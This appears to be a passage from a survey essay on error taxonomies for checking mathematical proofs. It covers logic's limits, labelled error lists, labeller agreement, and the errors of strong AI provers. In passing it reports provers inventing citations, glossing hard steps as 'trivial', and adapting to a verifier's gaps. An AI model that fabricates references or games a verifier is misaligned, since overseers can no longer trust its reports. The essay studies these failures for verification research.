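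There is also a much shorter list. Three of the formal fallacies that Stock names cover all 232:

- Undistributed middle is the error in "all cats are mammals, all dogs are mammals, so all cats are dogs". The two premises have mammals in common, but neither is about all mammals.
- Illicit process is drawing a conclusion about the whole of a class from premises that concern only part of it.
- The third type covers misuse of negative statements. Stock's example is "All salmon are fish, for neither salmon nor fish belong to the class mammalia". As he points out, a true conclusion can help to hide the error. It is easier to see if birds replace fish.

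So a short list of specific types can be complete, but only for arguments that really are syllogisms. Stock also gives this example: no courageous creature flies, the eagle is a courageous creature, so the eagle does not fly. Its form is valid, and the error is in the word "flies", which means "runs away" in the premise and "travels through the air" in the conclusion.

Propositional logic is the study of arguments built from whole sentences with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Infinitely many of these arguments are invalid, so nobody can write them all out, but a single test identifies them. The test assigns true or false to each basic sentence, in every possible combination. An argument is invalid if at least one combination makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For affirming the consequent ("if P then Q; Q; therefore P"), that combination is P false and Q true. With n basic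 sentences there are 2ⁿ combinations, so an argument with 30 of them may require more than a billion checks. The test always finishes, so a program could go through all possible arguments in order of length and print exactly the invalid ones.

In propositional logic, a decision procedure gives a verdict on every argument, so it identifies the invalid ones as well as the valid ones. This contradicts a complaint from informal logicians, reported in *Formal Logic’s Contribution To The Study Of Fallacies* (2002), that formal logic is lopsided because it has decision procedures for valid arguments but not for invalid ones.

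In first-order logic, a program can list every valid argument but not every invalid one. This logic adds "for every", "there is" and relations between objects to propositional logic, and can express most of mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that a finite set of rules is enough to derive the conclusion of any valid first-order argument from its premises. A program that writes out all possible derivations, shortest first, will therefore eventually produce every valid argument. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid.

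No program can list exactly the invalid arguments. Suppose a finite set of error patterns, with a mechanical rule for applying them, generated every invalid argument and no valid ones. We could then run that list alongside the list of valid arguments. Any given argument would eventually appear on one of the two, which would tell us whether it was valid. But Church and Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide validity for every argument.

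The following argument shows where the search for errors can fail. Its premises are "every object has an object above it" and "if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z", and its conclusion is "some object is above itself". To show that the argument is invalid, one needs a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. No finite case works, because going up from one object to the next must eventually lead back to an object already visited, and that object is then above itself. The whole numbers, with "above" meaning "greater than", are a counterexample, but a program that tried finite cases one after another would never reach it. Other methods can show that this argument is invalid, but Church and Turing's result implies that no mechanical method can do so for every invalid argument.

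It is even possible to construct an error that a given list lacks. Suppose a program can generate the list and every argument on it really is invalid. Write another program, D, which searches the list for one particular argument, A, and stops if it finds it. The premises of A describe how D works, and its conclusion is that D eventually stops. (Programmers know how to write a program that refers to its own text, so D can search for an argument about itself.)

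If D stops, A is valid, because one can derive each step of D's run from the premises until it stops. If D never stops, A is invalid, because the endless run makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Suppose A is on the list. Then D finds it and stops, so A is valid, which contradicts the assumption that the list holds only invalid arguments. Therefore A is not on the list, so D never stops and A is invalid.

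Adding A to the list produces a longer list that is missing another argument, so no finite number of additions can complete it. This result is stronger than Joseph's remark about infinity, because the valid arguments are also infinite, yet a program can list them all.

### Permitted rules and forbidden errors

A reader or a program can still check a proof despite the theorem. Gödel's rules are finite in number, and if an author writes out every line of a derivation and names the rule behind it, the checker can compare each line with its rule. One rule, *modus ponens*, permits the step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". An author can use it to argue from "n is divisible by 4" to "n is even". No rule permits the reverse step, so the checker can reject it without knowing that logicians call it affirming the consequent.

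This also avoids Massey's difficulty. The argument about n being even and greater than 2 passes, because another rule permits the step from "P and Q" to "P". When the checker rejects a derivation, this means only that the derivation fails to show that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the conclusion cannot follow. Checking a written derivation takes a finite number of steps, but finding out whether any derivation exists may take forever.

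Stock compared naming fallacies to putting up signposts at the turnings off "the road of truth". A list of permitted rules instead specifies which steps are allowed, so nobody has to know how many kinds of error there are. Mill's chapter *Fallacies Of Ratiocination* describes the rules of the syllogism as "a complete protection" against the more obvious errors of deduction, although he insisted that reasoning can be good without taking that form. A checker of formal derivations, by contrast, rejects sound reasoning until the author has put it into the required form and filled in every gap.

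A correct derivation also guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. Logicians have disagreed about whether a false premise counts as a fallacy. Whately listed it as one, but Joseph objected that careful attention to an argument can reveal that it is inconclusive, whereas attention to a false proposition alone cannot reveal that it is false. His distinction matters for proofs that cite other people's theorems, because a checker that treats a false theorem as a premise may accept every line.

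The theorem also depends on arguments having no length limit. Only finitely many texts fit on a page, so a complete list of the faulty one-page proofs exists in principle. But if a page holds 2,000 characters, each chosen from a set of 100, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could write the list down, and anyone who tried would have to judge every proof first.

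The theorem also doesn't show how often people make errors that are missing from a sensible list. The argument about program D was designed to be missing from the list, and a mathematician is unlikely to write it by accident. An incomplete list could still cover nearly all the errors that occur in practice.

### Specific types and catch-all types

Most proofs mix formulas with ordinary prose and leave out many steps, so they have no fixed set of permitted rules. Anyone who lists the types of errors in these proofs has to decide how broad to make each type.

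"Division by an expression that might be zero" is a specific error type. Readers will mostly agree about whether a proof contains it, and a tester can easily write examples. But it does not cover other mistakes, such as taking a square root and forgetting the negative solution, or swapping two limits without checking that this is allowed. Each of those can have its own type, and every new kind of mistake will need another.

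The category "unjustified step" leaves no such gap, but checking for it is the whole task of verification. The catch-all in ParaStepVerifier's prompt has the same weakness, as does Aristotle's single heading, the breach of the definition of a refutation.

Error types that are neither very broad nor very narrow can hide the same problem. To check for a "misapplied theorem", a reader can look up the theorem's conditions, but may need to write a proof to find out whether they hold. For example, a theorem about continuous functions applies only if the function is continuous, and proving that can be harder than the rest of the proof. Mathematicians also keep proving new theorems, so the knowledge needed to check for this one type of error keeps growing.

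Textbook writers face a milder version of the choice. Ronald Munson, whose classification Schmidt reviews, noted that broad categories don't draw attention to what is distinctive about each fallacy, while narrow ones become too numerous to remember. He preferred to lump fallacies together because he wanted to warn readers about common bad arguments. A teacher can accept gaps to keep a list memorable, but someone who wants to guarantee that no error gets through can't accept them.

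When a list combines specific error types with a catch-all, adding more specific types leaves less for the catch-all to cover. But whoever applies the catch-all must still be able to recognise an error that nobody has described.

In 1543, the French logician Peter Ramus suggested that every virtue of reasoning should have exactly one opposing vice, so that a complete account of good reasoning would produce a complete list of errors. This works for formal derivations. All their rules are written down, so a program can apply even a catch-all category like "a line that no rule permits". Nobody has written down all the rules for ordinary proofs. Authors write "clearly" or "by a similar argument", and whether such a step is acceptable depends on what their readers already know.

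## How error lists are built from labelled solutions and fallacy types

Developers usually build an error list from a model's wrong solutions. They collect and read the solutions, name each error, merge names that mean nearly the same thing, and define each remaining type. Several people then apply the definitions to a second sample, and the developers measure how often those people agree.

### From wrong solutions to named types

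In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) built an early list of this kind. They wanted to score step-by-step reasoning automatically, so they had to decide which errors the scores should detect. They read model-written explanations for problems from five datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and DROP contains passages with questions that require counting, adding or sorting. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, while CosmosQA and SemEval contain questions about everyday stories. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the explanations for four of the datasets, and those for GSM8K came from earlier research.

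The team looked for places where an explanation conflicted with the problem or with itself, and arrived at nine types:

- Factuality: a step contradicts the problem, for instance by crediting Anakin's ten fish to somebody called Locsin.
- Hallucination: a step adds irrelevant or false information.
- Commonsense: the model lacks general knowledge, such as the number of inches in a foot.
- Arithmetic: a step miscalculates, as in 20 × 20 = 40.
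- Missing step: the explanation leaves out something needed to reach the right answer.
- Coherency: steps contradict each other or do not hang together.
- Redundancy: a step gives true information that the answer does not need.
- Repetition: a step paraphrases an earlier one.
- Grammar: the wording is faulty.

The last three errors don't necessarily make an argument wrong. A verifier that rejected every solution containing a listed error would reject a sound proof for being repetitive, so anyone using this list as a threat model has to shorten it first.

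Five experts then labelled a second sample of 965 explanations, answering yes-or-no questions about the error types. Golovneva and colleagues had tried anonymous crowd workers, but struggled to get accurate labels from them even at more than $30 an hour. The experts took about two and a half minutes per explanation. They marked a missing step in 396 explanations, which made it by far the most common error.

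On the labelling form, the list's Coherency category became "Coherency and Logic" and also covered any conclusion without enough support. An unjustified step therefore counted as a listed error for the experts, although the published definition hardly covers it. Golovneva and colleagues did not claim that their list covered all possible reasoning errors, and their appendix on the labelling gives no figure for how often the experts agreed.

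### Where lists split and merge

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) aims to find mistakes in the synthetic problems and answers that developers use as training data. The researchers had three models of different sizes write 2,000 answers, then sorted the 610 wrong ones into three types. They also designed ten ways to make a question faulty and merged these into four types.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, took their main error categories from earlier studies and dropped types specific to one field, such as geometric errors. They grouped similar errors within each category, which produced 21 narrower types. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, trained small models to solve problems with a calculator and wrote a list of error types for diagnosing the models' failures.

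| List | Number of types | Origin | Catch-all type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues | 9 | Explanations of arithmetic, reading and everyday-knowledge questions | None |
| Liang and colleagues | 3 for answers, 4 for questions | Answers by three models; questions spoiled on purpose | None |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 21 | 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong | "Others", but it holds only copying mistakes and cases with no real error |
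| Dixit and colleagues | 11 | Calculator-using solutions to GSM8K problems | "Mixed or ambiguous", for failures with no clearly dominant type |

The lists are most detailed in the areas that most interested their makers. Dixit and colleagues have five types for errors in using the calculator, including calls with the wrong input and correct results that the model then misuses, but only one for bad reasoning before or apart from a calculator call. Yoshida and colleagues divide "Logical and Reasoning Errors" into eight types and calculation errors into four: wrong arithmetic, wrong algebra, miscounting, and mistakes about size or order. Liang and colleagues have one type for each of these two groups.

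Lists can also disagree about how serious an error is. A missing step is the most common error in Golovneva and colleagues' sample. Liang and colleagues classify it under "expression", which they define as surface problems that leave the underlying mathematics intact. That may be reasonable for a school exercise, but a step missing from a proof can contain all of the difficulty.

The division proof, which argues from a² = ab to a = b by dividing by a, would get a different label under each list. Liang and colleagues would class it as a logic error, which includes failing to consider all necessary cases, and Dixit and colleagues would class it as a reasoning error. Yoshida and colleagues' labellers could call it an algebraic misoperation or say that it uses a theorem without meeting its conditions. On Golovneva and colleagues' form it would probably go under Coherency and Logic. "Missing step"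 doesn't fit, because the claim is false and adding a step wouldn't make it true.

None of the four lists has a separate type for circular reasoning, which is one of Guo and colleagues' five types. This is probably because the lists come mainly from problems with a final answer, where a model has less opportunity to assume what it is supposed to prove.

Fallacy types are also hard to count. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) counts 28 in five datasets, after unifying the datasets' differing definitions of the same fallacy. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) counts 29 in the same five. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) reports that published lists range from 13 fallacies to more than 300. Some researchers also choose types for reasons other than coverage. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) merged overlapping fallacies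 from earlier lists into ten, chosen partly because they suit persuasive attacks on language models.

### How often labellers agree

Two labellers who chose types at random would still agree some of the time, so the raw share of agreements overstates how reliable a list is. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If P is the share of cases on which labellers agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

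κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each error type's share of the labels. Of the 610 wrong answers in MathDebugger, 52% have logic errors, 38% computational errors and 10% expression errors, so Pₑ is 0.52² + 0.38² + 0.10², or about 0.42. If two labellers agreed on 88% of the answers, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.79.

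Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare error types. Suppose two labellers sort 1,000 errors and each files 20 under circular reasoning, but only 14 of those are the same errors. They disagree about 12 errors, so they agree on 98.8%. Kappa is only 0.69, because they would agree on 96.1% by chance.

Liang and colleagues had two trained labellers judge each item independently, and report a kappa for each type on simple items, based on GSM8K, and on challenging ones, based on MATH:

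| Error type | Simple | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: logic | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Answer: computational | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Answer: expression | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Question: lack of conditions | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Question: unrealistic | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Question: expression | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Question: contradictions | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Agreement on computational errors is the highest of any type for simple items, but the lowest of the three answer types for challenging ones. Under the labellers' instructions, a wrong equation at the start is a logic error, and a mistake in working out a correct equation is computational. This may explain the low agreement on challenging items, because in a long piece of algebra it may be hard to tell where setting up the problem stops and working it out begins.

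These figures are high partly because of the labelling rules. Labellers recorded only the earliest error that invalidated a solution. If an answer set up the wrong equation and later evaluated 5 + 5 + 2 as 10, they labelled it a logic error and ignored the arithmetic error. Liang and colleagues also discarded the work of labellers whose accuracy fell below 90%, and excluded items with several independent errors that could not be put in order. Such items are not filtered out for a verifier in use. Recording only the earliest error also lowers the count of any error type that tends to come late in a solution.

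Language models are worse at naming error types. When Liang and colleagues told OpenAI's o3 that an answer was wrong and asked for one of the three types, it chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 52% for answering "logic" every time.

People agree less about fallacies in ordinary arguments. Helwe and colleagues collected the following figures from earlier datasets. For Reddit comments, Cohen's kappa, a version for two labellers, was 0.515, and it ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 for individual fallacies. For American political debates, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 1 also means perfect agreement, was between 0.46 and 0.60. Agreement was much higher when labellers only had to spot personal attacks, with a kappa of 0.79. These figures are not strictly comparable with MathDebugger's, because the tasks and the numbers of types differ, but the gap is large enough to take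 seriously.

LOGIC, a widely used collection of 2,449 fallacious arguments under 13 types, comes mostly from quiz websites, as *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) notes. For *Flee the Flaw* (2024), people labelled 400 of these arguments using 20 more detailed templates that covered four of the types. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.54, although quiz examples ought to be easy to label because they were written to illustrate a fallacy. The paper reports the templates' coverage as "0.83%", presumably meaning 83%, which would leave about one argument in six that fitted none of them.

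One reason for the disagreement is that fallacy types describe different aspects of an argument, so one argument can fit several types. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) defines LOGIC's deductive fallacy as any "error in the logical reasoning", which covers nearly every fallacy, and its intentional fallacy as deliberate action to support an argument incorrectly. A speaker who knowingly uses a word in two senses therefore commits an equivocation, a deductive fallacy and an intentional fallacy at once. The intentional type also combines different errors. According to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), it includes shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts. Lists for mathematics have similar overlaps. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025), for example, has separate types for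 "methodological errors" and "approach errors".

Readers may also label the same argument differently because they assume or know different things. Helwe and colleagues discuss an argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. A reader who thinks the two results are unrelated will call this false causality. Another may think the earlier win helps by making the candidate better known, and will call it causal oversimplification because other factors matter too. "Are you for America? Vote for me!" is a false dilemma only if the reader hears an unstated "or you are against America". A warning to use disinfectant against Covid-19 looks like an appeal to fear only to someone who knows that surfaces do not spread the disease.

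Helwe and colleagues therefore let a passage have several correct labels and give a model credit for any of them. People testing verifiers could do the same, but one example could then count toward the detection rates for several error types, so they could no longer treat those rates as separate evidence.

### Estimating how much a list misses

High agreement shows that people can apply a list consistently, but a list with large gaps can also have high agreement. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough estimate of the gaps. It says that

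chance that the next error is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of errors seen).

If labellers have found 200 errors and three types have appeared only once, the estimated share of future errors that fit no type seen so far is 3/200, or 1.5%. That is about 15 of the next 1,000 errors.

This works because any of the 200 errors could have come last. The last error's type would have been new only if none of the other 199 errors shared it, which is true of three errors out of 200, or 1.5%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a count of only three. Chance could easily have produced one such type or seven, which would give 0.5% or 3.5%.

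The estimate depends on how the list's makers merged their types. If they gave each of the 200 errors its own name, every type would appear once and the estimate would be 100%. The smallest type in Yoshida and colleagues' list has four cases, so the formula gives zero, but that may only mean that they merged rarer errors into larger types. Helwe and colleagues dropped fallacies that appeared in only one earlier work, which is sensible for keeping a list manageable but discards the evidence about what is missing. For the method to work properly, labellers should record rare errors separately before anyone merges them, and their form needs a box for "none of these".

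Labellers can also count only the errors they notice, so a kind of error too subtle for them to ever catch adds nothing to either number in the formula.

The method also assumes that the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In Golovneva and colleagues' CosmosQA explanations, the experts recorded eight of the nine error types, each at least three times. Applied to those explanations alone, the method would have estimated the chance of a new type as zero. The missing type was arithmetic errors, since arithmetic rarely comes up in questions about everyday stories. In the GSM8K explanations, they made up 7 of the 286 recorded errors, or 2.4%. The shares of familiar types varied even more between sources. Commonsense errors were 20% of those in GSM8K but less than 1% of those in SemEval.

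Changing the prover can have the same effect as changing the problems, and an adaptive prover changes the source deliberately. Even without adaptation, if a verifier misses unlisted errors more often than listed ones, the estimate is too low for the arguments it accepts. Training on the verifier's verdicts tends to make unlisted errors even more common, and the 200 errors collected before training will not show this increase.

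A hand-labelled sample can show which errors particular models made on particular problems at one date. Yoshida and colleagues published their list in September 2026, but their sample comes from Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 Meta model. They examined only solutions with a wrong final answer, so the sample leaves out flawed solutions that reached the right one. They also excluded problems on which the model ran out of space, so errors typical of long solutions may be missing. The second most common error, with 69 cases, was misreading figures and tables, and they suggest studying models that can process images as well as text.

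There is some evidence that the list applies more widely. Reminders based on its common error types, such as to check a theorem's conditions, improved accuracy in three families of models when added to the prompt. This suggests that models of similar size share many of the listed errors, but we can infer little from it about which other errors those models make, or about stronger provers, whose mix of errors may be different.

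## Errors found in the proofs of the strongest models

The cleanest way to test whether one error list fits both weak and strong provers is to give them the same problems and sort their failures with that list. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* with GPT-5.5-xhigh, an OpenAI model run at very high effort, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker open model.

### Two provers on the same problems

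The benchmark has 245 problems that require a proof or a full derivation. Two hundred are at undergraduate level and come from course exams and textbooks, and the other 45 are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Kong and colleagues removed problems on which the models' proofs consistently passed, and experts with doctoral-level training checked the rest.

To grade the proofs, the researchers trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert reports. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones. According to the verifier, GPT-5.5-xhigh solved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B solved 27.0% and 16.7%.

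Kong and colleagues sorted the failures into ten types in four groups. The table's last column covers a separate test in which GPT-5.5-xhigh, as the verifier, accepted 112 flawed proofs.

| Type | What goes wrong | Failed proofs by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Failed proofs by Intern-S2-Preview-35B | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strategy-level errors | | 41 (43.6%) | 48 (27.1%) | 11 (9.8%) |
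| Wrong proof intent | Misjudges whether the claim is true, or what to prove | 27 | 36 | 0 |
| Problem misinterpretation | Misreads an object or condition and solves a different problem | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| All assumption errors | | 12 (12.8%) | 17 (9.6%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| Unjustified assumption | Adds a condition that the problem does not contain | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Theorem misapplication | Uses a theorem without checking or meeting its conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
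| All reasoning errors | | 26 (27.7%) | 81 (45.8%) | 74 (66.1%) |
| Unjustified logical leap | Asserts a substantial intermediate claim without adequate proof | 13 | 41 | 51 |
| Circular reasoning | Uses the conclusion, or an equivalent claim, as a premise | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Mathematical fact error | Relies on a false formula, inequality or other statement | 8 | 18 | 5 |
| Computational error | Slips in algebra, calculus or counting | 1 | 11 | 15 |
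| All structural errors | | 2 (2.1%) | 18 (10.2%) | 25 (22.3%) |
| Incomplete argument | Omits a case or a key derivation, or stops early | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Citation error | Refers to the wrong step or lemma within the proof | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Other | | 13 (13.8%) | 13 (7.3%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| Total | | 94 | 177 | 112 |

Strategy-level errors are the largest group for GPT-5.5-xhigh, and reasoning errors are the largest for Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Kong and colleagues infer that even a strong model can commit to a wrong direction before it begins its derivation. But the percentages exaggerate the shift toward strategy-level errors. The stronger model made nearly as many of them as the weaker one (41 versus 48), and they make up more of its failures because it made far fewer reasoning errors (26 versus 81) and structural errors (2 versus 18).

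All ten named types occur in both models' failures, so a list built from Intern-S2-Preview-35B's failures alone could have included every named type found in GPT-5.5-xhigh's.

The possible exception is "Other", whose share is almost twice as large for the stronger model. With only 13 cases for each model, a gap this wide would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Kong and colleagues don't break down this category, and the Good–Turing method can't estimate how many types are missing until somebody names the errors in the category.

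Some of the proofs counted as failures may be valid. If the verifier made errors on the whole benchmark at the same rates as on the held-out proofs, it would have wrongly rejected about 37 valid proofs by GPT-5.5-xhigh and about 10 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The number is higher for GPT-5.5-xhigh, the stronger model, because it writes more valid proofs. The true numbers are probably lower, since Kong and colleagues chose the held-out proofs for being hard to judge. Any valid proofs among the failures would fit none of the ten error types, so they might account for some of the "Other" cases.

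### Errors a model avoids but does not notice

For the verification test, experts read 888 model-written proofs. They distinguished fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It showed that the circle is the only stationary curve, meaning that slight changes which preserve the area barely affect its length, and concluded that it must be the shortest. The experts marked this error as fatal, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. For example, x³ has a single stationary point, at x = 0, but no minimum. The proof also contained a mix-up between two sign conventions, which the experts marked as recoverable.

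Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 15 contained computational errors, 14 were incomplete and 11 referred to the wrong step. In its own failed proofs, it made each of those errors only once. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid an error in its own proofs and still overlook it in proofs it didn't write.

The contrast may be weaker than it looks. Various models wrote the 888 proofs, and Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which an automatic verifier's verdicts varied. Proofs with only recoverable errors also counted as flawed, so some misses may be as minor as a wrong step number.

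The last column of the table doesn't give detection rates either, because Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the 888 proofs contained each type of error. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted no proofs with wrong proof intent, the most common error in its own proofs. Such errors may be easy to spot, or the test may have included very few.

GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when it also had to give the right reason. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict about matters such as routine omissions and notation. Among eleven models compared on 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both tests, better provers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

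### From olympiad solutions to research proofs

The provers of early 2025 failed at much easier problems. For *Proof or Bluff?*, four experienced olympiad competitors graded 264 solutions by eleven models to the six problems of that year's USA Math Olympiad. The best model earned about 30% of the marks, and most earned less than 5%. *Brains vs. Bytes* found that almost none of the olympiad solutions it examined were correct.

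The graders for *Proof or Bluff?* assigned the first failure in each solution to one of four classes: Logic (fallacies and unjustified leaps), Assumption (unproven or false premises), Creativity (fundamentally wrong strategies), and Algebra/Arithmetic (miscalculations). Logic errors were the most common, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Miscalculations were already uncommon for most models, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 made no critical ones.

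Creativity errors included solutions to a game problem in which the model argued that the wrong player wins. Kong and colleagues would call this wrong proof intent, so GPT-5.5-xhigh's most common error was already known in 2025. Invented citations had no class of their own, although they were among Gemini-2.5-Pro's most frequent mistakes. All four of its attempts at the sixth problem cited work that the graders could not find.

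In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The public models they tried wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also published its own attempts and, after hearing from experts, thought at least five were probably correct. Another, in which it had been confident, turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The organisers did not formally grade this batch, so it provides little evidence of which types of error were common.

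The second batch, in June 2026, was much more informative. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 proofs by four AI systems, with at least two referees per proof. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Many of the errors in the other proofs fit types from older lists. In one problem, some weights add up to 1, and each is selected independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the selected weights add up to at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two must be selected, which happens only 35.2% of the time, so the inequality fails. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles correctly handled every p above 1/3, the easier part, but its proof for the other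 values rested on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. The system presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the cited sources did not seem to contain it. The lemma could count as a mathematical fact error, an unjustified leap or a false citation.

The referees often saw proofs that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". o3-mini used "trivial" in much the same way a year earlier.

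Other errors had precedents. Momus, a system from Princeton, tried to prove that the answer to one problem was no when it was yes. For another problem, about a variant of the paper Möbius band, it relied on a theorem that did not apply to the maps in question. Its developers report that technical faults corrupted some of its runs, so its results may not reflect what its underlying model can do. The human researchers behind the seventh problem also spent two or three hours trying to prove something false before they found a counterexample.

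References were a more general weakness. Referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs. At least 12 proofs cited a source that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. Some solutions to the Möbius problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, even reusing its labels, without citing it. Failing to credit a source is bad scholarship but not a reasoning error. Under the referees' rules, it could not by itself lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions".

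Experts do not always agree on research proofs. *RMA* (2026) used expert reviewers to compare AI systems on First Proof problems and called a verdict on the first batch "inconclusive" if the reviewers disagreed. Barkallah and colleagues left out one error-prone system from the second batch and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 24 errors across 16 proofs, too few to estimate a detection rate for each of ten error types.

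First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch in October, for which another 30 experts reviewed solutions to ten new problems. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, solved nine of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scores correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's. First Proof considers this a substantial improvement, so the problem with references may be shrinking too.

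*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof in the third batch could get a negative score, while a blank got zero. Siege, an Anthropic system, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If provers learn to withhold low-confidence proofs, a growing share of the errors that reach a verifier will be ones the prover missed.

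In a small economics case study, Koren (2026, *Theorist Toolbox*) used Claude Opus 4.8 to design incentives against grade inflation. In one run, a second model tried to refute the results, and together the two models caught three false claims, including one that a scheme would balance its budget. In another run, an AI reviewer rejected a plan to reward honest grading because the method requires a scoring statistic that depends on what the grader knows, and the plan's statistic did not. The budget claim fits the existing category of mathematical fact errors, and the grading plan fits theorem misapplication. However, Koren studied only one problem and warns that nobody has verified the mathematics in his draft.

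### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can be valid at every step and still not answer the intended question. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a proof for Problem 728 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős intended that version. Commenters later regarded the problem as fully solved, but *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) calls the original statement ambiguous and credits the AI only with answering a strengthened formulation.

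Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean, which can check that each step follows but not that the proof answers the question Erdős meant. A verifier that looks for listed errors in each step has the same limitation. "Problem misinterpretation" would cover a prover that misread a clear question, but it doesn't fit well if the question has two reasonable readings, because then the fault is in the question.

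Some Erdős problems are unambiguous. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom notes that Erdős clearly said either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture would count, so the AI's disproof solved the problem. People who set problems can remove ambiguity in advance. When a problem could be read as several questions, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

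If the question is clear, a verifier can compare it with what the proof establishes. Barkallah and colleagues run this comparison as a separate check, which makes sense because a proof can answer a different question even when every step is correct.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that within four days three had been withdrawn and 14 repaired, which is 2.4% of the manuscripts. The share may well rise as mathematicians read more of them. These figures come from OpenAI's record of changes, not from an expert review of the whole collection, and they do not show which types of error were involved.

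In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results had a complete Lean proof, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If Lean works correctly, such a mismatch is the main way a result with a complete Lean proof could still be wrong.

### Old types in harder settings

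Whether these errors are new depends partly on how broadly the error types are defined. The next table shows where six of them fit among the four classes in *Proof or Bluff?* and Kong and colleagues' ten types, though some placements are debatable.

| Error | Class in *Proof or Bluff?* | Type in Kong and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to prove the wrong answer | Creativity | Wrong proof intent |
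| Passing off a hard step as "standard" | Logic | Unjustified logical leap |
| Relying on a false lemma | Assumption | Mathematical fact error |
| Using a theorem where it does not apply | Assumption | Theorem misapplication |
| Citing a paper for a result it does not contain | Assumption | No specific type |
| Proving an unintended reading of an ambiguous problem | None | None |

The four broad classes from 2025 cover five of the six errors, which suggests that research-level provers mostly make known types of errors on harder problems. But the Assumption class covers three errors that a verifier would have to find in different ways. The verifier could expose a false lemma with a counterexample, a misapplied theorem by checking the theorem's conditions, and a misquoted paper by reading it. A verifier with no access to the literature might do well on the Assumption class as a whole while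 missing nearly all the misquoted papers.

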